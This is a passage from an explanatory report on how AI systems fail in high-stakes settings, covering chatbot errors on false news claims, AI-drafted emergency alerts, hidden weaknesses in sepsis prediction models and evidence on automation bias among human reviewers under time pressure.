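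From February 2026, Full Fact asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about false claims in current news, just before publishing its own article on each claim. Its staff judged the answers and found 39 major errors in five months. In one, Grok identified a fire near Glasgow's main railway station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so the error rate is unknown. The questions were also harder than most, because they dealt with claims that had already misled people.

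The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors too. Like Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok, it identified a video of a gas explosion in Russia as a fire in Belfast. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact's corrections were online by then, so the retest doesn't show what the website would have answered earlier. OpenAI pointed out that the test had not used the ordinary version of ChatGPT, and that the questions contained links to posts instead of the images.

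The second round of Full Fact's test shows how much chatbots' accuracy depends on someone else having published the right answer. After Full Fact published its article, every model that had accepted a fake photo of an aircraft window as real corrected its answer, but two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of the Earth as real. In the first minutes of an emergency, there may be no published correction for a chatbot to find.

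Google's AI Overviews make mistakes even though they draw on live search results. *Обзоры искусственного интеллекта Google поймали на галлюцинациях*, 360.ru's Russian-language summary of a test for the New York Times, reports that even the latest version was right only about nine times in ten. Two identical searches a few seconds apart could produce one right answer and one wrong one. The summary also repeats an estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. At five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, that estimate holds only if a large share of searches produce an AI Overview.

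Questions that require calculations are harder still. Xiao, Basu and colleagues asked seven language models 75 questions about their Texas database and scored each answer out of 5, mostly by fixed rules. With four existing methods of connecting a model to a database, every model averaged below 2. With the team's own system, which uses a map of concepts drawn up by experts, the averages ranged from 1.65 to 3.56.

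Thirteen of the questions tested whether the answer disclosed missing data. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the team's system scored 4.4 on these, compared with 0.8 to 2.9 for the existing methods. The system uses a fixed rule to find missing-data codes such as −999 and pass a warning to the model, so it doesn't rely on the model to detect them. The team wrote the questions for its own database and didn't adapt the existing methods to it, which probably widened the difference.

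None of these tests compared an older and a newer model on the same emergency questions, so it is unclear how much using a newer model helps in an emergency. Access to official alerts, by contrast, made a large difference in the one test that measured its effect.

### Can chatbots improve public alerts?

People write poor alerts too. After a wildfire in 2017, heavy rain threatened Montecito, California, with mudslides. According to Grist, Santa Barbara County told residents of the "voluntary evacuation zone" to be ready to leave, when most of them should have left immediately. The mudslide killed 23 people. Jeannette Sutton, who studies warnings at the University at Albany, described another problem in her testimony, which is that neighbouring authorities use different words for similar instructions, such as "evacuation warning" and "voluntary evacuation" (Sutton, 2025).

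Some alerts to mobile phones may also have only 90 characters, according to Snair, Miller and Erwin in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*. They give an invented example in which an alert about a chemical leak tells people to "initiate SIP protocols". Few residents would know that this means staying indoors.

A real alert about flooding on the San Juan River in New Mexico shows how AI can improve a warning but also lose information. The alert began "Breeched banks. The water is rising. EVACUATE NOW." It did not name the sender or the area to evacuate. At Grist's request, Sutton had software from the company EM1 revise it. The new version named the county and added instructions to head for higher ground and not to walk or drive through floodwater. It left marked blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates, which is much safer than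 inventing a place. But it also dropped two facts from the original, that the river had broken its banks and that the shelter had room for camper vans.

EM1's executives say their model writes better alerts than almost any human emergency manager. The company used Sutton's research to train the model, so neither the company's own tests nor Sutton's example is an independent trial of it. None of EM1's roughly 100 public clients uses the software to automate weather alerts yet.

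Studies comparing human and AI writing mainly measure how people react. In February 2025, researchers in Austin, Texas, ran Facebook advertisements about preparing for cold weather, some written by people and some by AI. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025), the AI versions caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human versions made people feel safer. The article gives no figures, and the study tested advertisements rather than live alerts.

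PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes an experiment with the opposite result. Participants, whose average age was just over 20, found identical messages less credible when the researchers attributed them to AI. Both findings can be true, since a text may be persuasive until readers learn that a machine wrote it. A planned experiment, *To run or not to run*, would show 420 people a hurricane alert from a person or an AI system, with or without a wrong shelter address.

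Fixed templates are better supported by evidence. Sutton's team tested standard wording for blackouts, police incidents, infectious diseases, heavy snow and chemical leaks. Participants understood and believed these messages more than messages in the usual style, and felt more able to act on them. UAlbany describes an online tool that builds such alerts for more than 50 kinds of event. Experts wrote and tested the wording in advance, so an official only has to supply the facts. Nobody seems to have compared the templates directly with a chatbot's drafts.

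Official wording matters most in an alert's instructions, where a mistake is most likely to hurt someone. *CrisiText* (2025) trained language models to write warnings and found that, without official guidance, they could learn to describe the threat but struggled to give accurate advice on what to do.

Chatbots could also be used to translate emergency messages. On 9 April 2025, the National Weather Service stopped translating its warnings into other languages. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) examines whether generative AI could translate instructions on surviving an earthquake. Its model for success is Météo, an older system that translated about 80% of weather messages and sent the rest to human translators. A chatbot that translates everything does not set aside the difficult passages for a human.

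Most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but experts told Grist that many already do, through personal or free accounts. Agencies may therefore have no record of which alerts a chatbot drafted. Someone writing their first alert in a hurry is also less likely than an experienced official to recognise a bad draft.

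## Why do these errors pass the tests made before use?

Before a risk model goes into use, its developer usually trains it on part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. A good result shows that the model works on cases like those in the data. It is much weaker evidence about cases that are missing from the data, that are very rare or whose outcome nobody established. Hospital sepsis models are a well-documented example, because independent teams have tested them on hundreds of thousands of patients.

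### The Epic model outside its developer's data

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

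In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was only 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the septic patients (a sensitivity of 33%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

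University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Both figures can therefore be accurate, but Epic's figure measures how well the model predicted sepsis that doctors had recognised.

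Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results differed so much between hospitals that chance explains almost none of the variation.

### When training and test data have the same gap

If a developer splits one set of records at random, both parts have the same gaps. Suppose a region had 1,000 floods, but the records contain only 700 because nobody reported the other 300, all in remote valleys. A model catches 90% of the recorded floods and 20% of the unrecorded ones. A test on the records gives a recall of 90%, but the true figure is

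(0.9 × 700 + 0.2 × 300) / 1,000 = 69%

The sepsis studies have a gap of this kind. Epic's second version caught 60% of cases, but that figure leaves out the septic patients whom Wong and colleagues excluded because they lacked an early blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Counting them as misses lowers the share caught to about 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699) and 54% at Emory.

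Errors can also stay hidden because developers normally use the same definition of sepsis to train and test a model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one model's scores with three definitions for 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The researchers had trained the model on the first definition in the table.

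| Definition | Typical use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The number of patients counted as septic more than doubles from one definition to another, although the patients and their scores are the same. A hospital that looks at only one definition cannot tell how much its result depends on that choice.

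Definitions also determine whether a warning counts as early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3. An alert two hours before that onset would count as early in a test, but it would come five hours after the clinicians' average starting time. Eight cases are limited evidence for a general figure, and it is easier to decide from a written description than on a busy ward.

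### How averages hide rare failures

Suppose dangerous cases make up 0.5% of the data, and a model's average error is e on dangerous and ordinary cases alike. If the error on the dangerous cases doubles, the mean error becomes

0.995e + 0.005 × 2e = 1.005e

If dangerous cases make up 0.5% of a test set and a model's errors on them double, the mean error rises by only 0.5%, assuming those errors were the same size as the others to begin with. A developer could easily mistake that rise for the normal variation between training runs. Even if the errors on dangerous cases had started ten times as large as the others, doubling them would raise the mean by less than 5%. This is how the FourCastNet versions trained without strong tropical storms could score well on global weather.

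An overall AUROC can hide weaker performance in the group with most of the cases. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. About two-thirds of all visits ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Roughly half of the pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC therefore compare an admitted patient who had sepsis with a patient without sepsis who was not admitted. Patients who are not admitted are usually much less ill, so this comparison is easier than finding the septic patients among those admitted.

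Summarising each hospital stay with a single score can also make a model look better. Tuttle and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.86 for the second Epic model when they counted each stay once, but 0.62 when they judged its predictions hour by hour. The first method uses a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, so any earlier false alerts for that patient are not counted. For other patients, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alert, while the median stay with sepsis was almost seven days.

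Hospitals often mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later ones that came when sepsis was near. The hourly figures depend on the time windows researchers choose, and Tuttle's team tested a general version of the model. Wong and colleagues tested locally tuned versions and measured AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions about the next four hours.

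### What 20 storms without a miss can prove

Suppose a model warns of all 20 severe storms in a test. Let p be its true miss rate, and assume that the storms are independent. The probability of a test without a single miss is

(1 − p)^20

To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

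If the true miss rate were higher than about 14%, a perfect result would occur less than 5% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence against a miss rate of 20% but weak evidence against one of 10%, because a model that misses one storm in ten would still have no misses in 12% of such tests.

The same calculation works for any number of events. For larger numbers, the limit is close to 3/n.

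| Severe events, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A town that has one severe storm every five years would need about 1,500 years of records to reach the last row. Developers can combine data from many towns, but a storm that hits ten of them adds ten records and only one independent test. A single miss among the 20 storms would raise the limit from 13.9% to 21.6%.

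A small sample can reveal a serious fault. The hurricane removal experiment used only 20 Category 5 storms, but that was enough because the versions trained without strong storms failed consistently. The same number of successes would have been much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

Large data sets can also contain very few relevant cases. Dutta and colleagues' 198,494 visits included 1,397 hospital admissions from obstetric care. Under Sepsis-3, only one of these patients had sepsis, and the AUROC for the group was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.81). Under the surveillance definition, one patient also had sepsis, but the AUROC was 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05). The team calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling its data. With a single septic patient, resampling varies only the patients without sepsis, so the intervals look precise but don't show how the model would score the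 next septic patient.

Checks on the data have the same limit. Dutta and colleagues confirmed the accuracy of their data queries and sepsis definitions by reviewing 35 randomly chosen patient records. Even if all 35 were right, an error rate of up to 8% would remain plausible. If the team drew the records from all visits, only about one of the 35 would have involved sepsis.

### Outcomes that nobody looked for

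Hospital records show that a patient had sepsis only if someone tested or treated the patient for it. Researchers call it the *selective labels* problem when data contain an outcome only for cases in which someone acted or checked. A test of an AI system on such data counts the remaining cases as safe or leaves them out.

Suppose 200 patients have sepsis. Doctors recognise it in 150 and miss it in the other 50, so the records list those 50 as not septic. A hospital compares two models.

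| | Alerts among the 150 recognised | Alerts among the 50 missed | Recall in the test | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 5 | 80% | 62.5% |
| Model B | 105 | 35 | 70% | 70% |

The hospital would choose model A, although model B catches more sepsis. Model B's most useful feature is that it would alert doctors to 35 patients they had missed, compared with five for model A. The test counts those 35 alerts as false alarms, which lowers model B's score.

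In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as septic only after receiving antibiotics and having blood or another body fluid cultured. The study therefore missed anyone with sepsis who never received treatment. Alerts can also change who meets this definition. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet it, and the alert is more likely to count as correct. But if early treatment prevents the organ damage that the definition also requires, the alert may count as wrong.

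Wong and colleagues looked for signs of such an effect and found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals switched models. The previous version had already raised alerts in the same way, so a large change in doctors' behaviour was unlikely. This is reassuring, but the mix of patients with sepsis could still have changed.

The direct remedy is to establish the outcome for a random sample of patients, whether or not a doctor or model suspected anything. This takes a lot of work when misses are rare. If 0.5% of patients without an alert had unrecognised sepsis, reviewers would have to examine the records of about 600 such patients for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

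### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A model can also base its warnings on what doctors already suspect. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures, antibiotics or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when organs receive too little oxygen. These orders go into the electronic record the model uses. If the model then raises the patient's score, its prediction may be correct but give the doctors no new information. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the model's input.

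Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on the first Epic model, which used antibiotics as an input. They analysed 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered fluids, antibiotics, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

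| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the Epic model did no better than guessing, as its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Part of this drop occurred because any model has less information early in a stay. To separate this effect from the Epic model's reliance on doctors' actions, the team built a basic model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. The basic model's AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Lack of early data therefore probably explains more than half of the Epic model's decline, and reliance on doctors' actions could explain much of the rest.

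### Does the revised model do better?

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 stays in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version was better at every site.

The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they cut off the scores at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. When they used the first lactate order instead, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but a measure that combines recall and the share of correct alerts rose. This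 suggests the restriction also changed the mix of patients, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

The same alert threshold for the new version can catch a different share of cases at each hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

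### Do sepsis alerts help patients?

A model could rank patients well without improving their care, for example if treatment starts no sooner. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three of 11 studies measured patients' outcomes or treatment in addition to accuracy.

The largest reported benefit comes from the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, developed at Johns Hopkins University. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 hospital visits, in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts.

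That study did not assign patients at random. Clinicians may respond faster when a ward is well staffed or a patient's signs are clear, and both could improve survival even without an alert. HealthDay repeats the university's claim that the system has already reduced deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals, but a comparison of patients within five hospitals cannot support a claim that strong.

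Randomised studies have so far given better evidence of faster treatment than of fewer deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one in which 598 emergency patients with sepsis at a single hospital received either standard care or care with an automated alert that also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the first 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the standard care group. The pharmacist may have contributed as much to these improvements as the prediction did.

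The second study, in Thailand, compared 256 patients whose doctors received machine learning alerts with 318 whose doctors did not. The share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics was already 50 minutes without alerts, which left little time to save, and it fell to 46 minutes with them.

*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after an emergency department introduced alerts for nurses. This comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the alerts from that of other changes in care over the same period. These studies tested different systems in different hospitals, so a benefit from one system is not evidence that another works.

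### Tests that can expose hidden errors

A random split can leave the test data similar to the training data even when no record appears in both. Suppose each flood produces ten records, and a developer sets aside a random 20% of all records for testing. For any test record, the chance that the other nine records of the same flood are also in the test set is 0.2^9, or about one in two million. The model has therefore almost always learned from other records of the floods it is tested on. Developers can prevent this by holding back whole floods or regions. Holding back a whole period also makes the test data less similar to the training data.

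Dutta and colleagues trained their model on visits from January to May 2023, tested it on visits from March to August 2024, and found no decline in performance. Testing on a later period can reveal that a model depends on conditions that have since changed. But the test data came from the same hospitals, which recorded sepsis in the same way, so any gap in the training records remained in the test records. A period of a few months may also contain no rare events. Testing on a region left out of training has similar limits, because its records may omit small floods, as the other regions' records do.

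Researchers can test whether a model handles something it has never seen by removing one kind of event from its training data, as the hurricane researchers did. A hospital could remove every patient with one type of infection, train a new copy of the model and test it on those patients. However, the new copy may behave differently from the version in use. The test also cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of, because researchers can remove only events that somebody recorded.

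In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about current patients, but nobody treating them sees the scores. Both Dutta's and Tuttle's teams tested their models this way. The model has to work with the data available at the time, even when test results are late or missing, and its alerts cannot influence which patients doctors treat. Researchers can then compare when each alert occurred with when doctors acted on their own. The hospital has to do without the new alerts during the trial. Wong and colleagues considered a silent trial of both versions ideal but not feasible, because their hospitals relied on the model for patient care.

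A silent trial does not solve the selective labels problem, since doctors still decide whom to test. If neither the doctors nor the model detects a patient's sepsis, the trial records the absence of an alert as correct. The trial also cannot measure whether alerts would help patients, because doctors do not see the alerts and so cannot act on them, ignore them or follow wrong ones.

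## How well do people catch wrong outputs, and what changes when time is short?

A model can pass its tests and still be wrong in use, so organisations usually have a person check its output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence, can undermine this check. People may overlook a danger because the system did not flag it (an error of omission), or follow its wrong advice (an error of commission).

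A person who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement does not prove automation bias. Researchers therefore count how often someone answers correctly alone, then switches to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier medical studies found such switches in 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

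### Dermatologists and a chatbot that cites sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 questions each. After answering each question alone, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search medical texts and cite them. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

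Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts also make it possible to separate the decisions by whether CORA was right:

| | Decisions | Physicians right alone | Physicians right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

Wrong advice cut the physicians' accuracy by about a third. In 44 decisions, both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, and none ended with a right answer. CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the physicians would have done slightly better by copying it every time.

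When physicians had the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer. If they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Checking the sources protected them only if the sources looked irrelevant. These figures cover just 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so questions with misleading sources may also have been harder in other ways.

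### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

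*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% for the doctors with error-free advice and 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The share of cases with the right leading diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, their average score on the three altered ones was

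2 × 73.3 − 84.9 ≈ 62%

The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so extreme haste does not explain the result. Every doctor had access to advice, so the trial cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than none. The training did not prevent the damage but may have reduced it, which the trial could not test without an untrained group for comparison.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong. A system in everyday use may be wrong far less often, and although rarer errors do less harm in total, each one is probably harder to notice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military that attributes over-reliance to how people divide their limited attention. Someone who has just confirmed 200 correct outputs has little reason to examine the next one closely,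 especially when other work is waiting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

Even a reviewer who pays full attention needs stronger evidence to overrule a more reliable system. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) presents a mathematical model of how people combine AI advice with other information. In a simple case with two possible answers that were equally likely beforehand, it gives

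odds that the AI is right = R^β / E

Here R is the odds that the AI is right in general, E is the strength of the reviewer's evidence against its answer, and β is the weight the reviewer gives to the AI's advice. An unbiased reviewer has a β of 1, and a reviewer with a higher β gives the advice too much weight. Suppose the reviewer notices something that is 20 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right, so E = 20.

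| AI's error rate | R | Reviewer's estimate that the AI is right, β = 1 | The same, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 17% | 29% |
| 2% | 49 | 71% | 94% |

Given the same evidence, both reviewers reject the less reliable system's output and accept the more reliable system's output. With the 2% error rate, the unbiased reviewer is right to accept the output, even though 29% of the outputs accepted on such evidence are wrong. The bias makes the reviewer far too confident. This calculation assumes that the AI's errors and the reviewer's evidence are independent, so it is too optimistic if the AI and the reviewer rely on the same faulty record.

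Experiments on face matching, in which people decide whether two photos show the same person, support part of this argument. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which participants relied more on a more accurate algorithm even without being told how accurate it was. In another study, participants followed the same AI more often when the researchers described it as more accurate. Both studies concern reliance in general, so they do not show how quickly the share of errors detected falls as errors become rarer.

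Reviewers can also overrule outputs that were right. In one of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 86 people matched faces, and the AI was right for 92.5% of the pairs. When participants saw the AI's answer together with the faces, they caught 72% of its errors, which made up 5.4% of all decisions, but they wrongly overruled it in another 5.6%. Their accuracy was 92.3%, almost the same as the AI's alone.

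The balance would be worse if errors were rarer. At the same rates, reviewers of 1,000 outputs with 20 errors would catch about 14 errors and spoil about 59 correct outputs. They would probably overrule the AI less often if they knew that only 2% of its outputs were wrong, but then more of the 20 errors would get through.

### How time pressure affects reliance

*Deciding Fast and Slow* also describes an experiment on decision time. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using information such as past failures and weekly study time. They first practised on 15 cases, and the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction.

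Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. In the unaltered cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time regardless of the time limit, so extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree. The estimated increase in rejections of reversed predictions was about one percentage point per extra second, but the 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 1.8, and each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit.

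A common explanation is *anchoring*, people's tendency to start from the first answer they see and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry may stop sooner and end up closer to the AI's answer.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested 316 people on logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could keep working after it ended. One group saw the AI's advice immediately, while another had to answer alone first.

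| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Followed inferior or wrong advice, no timer | The same, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

Among people who saw the advice immediately, reliance on flawed advice rose by 18 percentage points under time pressure, but their score fell by only three points. Most of the advice was good, so following it more often brought some right answers. People without AI lost 15 points under time pressure, so the advice was more useful when time was short. An organisation that measured only average performance could easily overlook the increased reliance on flawed advice.

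In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a timer. Reliance on flawed advice was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, which was not a significant increase. Participants kept working quickly after the timer disappeared, which may have hidden its effect, so the team gave each participant in the larger experiment only one condition.

The effect also depended on the person. Participants who often followed flawed advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, with or without a timer. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify these people in advance. An organisation would probably learn more from watching how reviewers handle known errors.

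### Experts under a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI made realistic errors because it had learned from one set of images and the test also used others.

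These estimates can affect treatment. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, and if a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation. The team therefore counted cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second one were both on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown.

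The countdown did not make these switches more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. The experts' average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The team also measured how far the experts moved towards the advice:

reliance = |second − first| / (|second − first| + |second − AI|)

Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI says 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. Reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5, and the compromise has moved the sample across the 25% limit. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates.

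Overall, the AI still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The 7% may overstate automation bias, because some experts could have changed their estimates after two weeks even without advice. The study recorded only 38 such switches in total, so it could have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on how often they occur.

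### When a shortage of time reduces reliance

The effect of time pressure seems to depend on the stage at which people are short of time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants made a first decision, saw a simulated recognition system's answer and then made a final decision. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved accuracy most when they had seen the faces only briefly, but its wrong answers reduced accuracy at every time limit.

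Each participant saw only two wrong answers from the system at each time limit, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people handle errors. An earlier version with an easier set of faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that participants were already so accurate without help that the system could barely improve their accuracy.

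*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separately varied how long participants had to form a first answer and how long they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants followed the AI more often when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of having longer for the first answer depended on the task.

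People in a hurry may tend to keep the answer they already have, which would explain these findings. They keep the AI's answer if they see it first, but need time to change their own if they have already given one. Hua and colleagues limited the time for looking at the faces, so their participants probably held their first judgements less firmly. No single experiment has tested this whole explanation.

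*Under Pressure*, a thesis from Utrecht University, found that participants tended to disagree with poor AI advice when they had enough time. Time pressure reduced this tendency but did not make them follow good AI advice more often.

### Do explanations and warnings help?

An AI's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, though it could also help a reviewer find a flaw in the AI's reasoning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from language models increased people's reliance on the AI mainly when its prediction was wrong. The explanations did not improve overall accuracy, and the most persuasive ones slowed participants down considerably.

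*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises similar evidence from medicine. In one randomised experiment, systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis on the screen.

A rating of an individual answer may be more useful than an argument for it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

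Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which helped. The lights can also fail when all the models make the same mistake, and a green light would then give doctors another reason to accept the error.

Paying people for correct answers has mixed effects. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with AI advice gave more correct answers when money was at stake, and they asked for advice less often when they had the choice. Payment made people somewhat more willing to withhold judgement, but access to AI advice still made them much less willing. This matters in an emergency because a confident wrong answer about a dam's safety may not lead to the inspection that "we don't know" could have prompted.

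### What does a forced first judgement cost?

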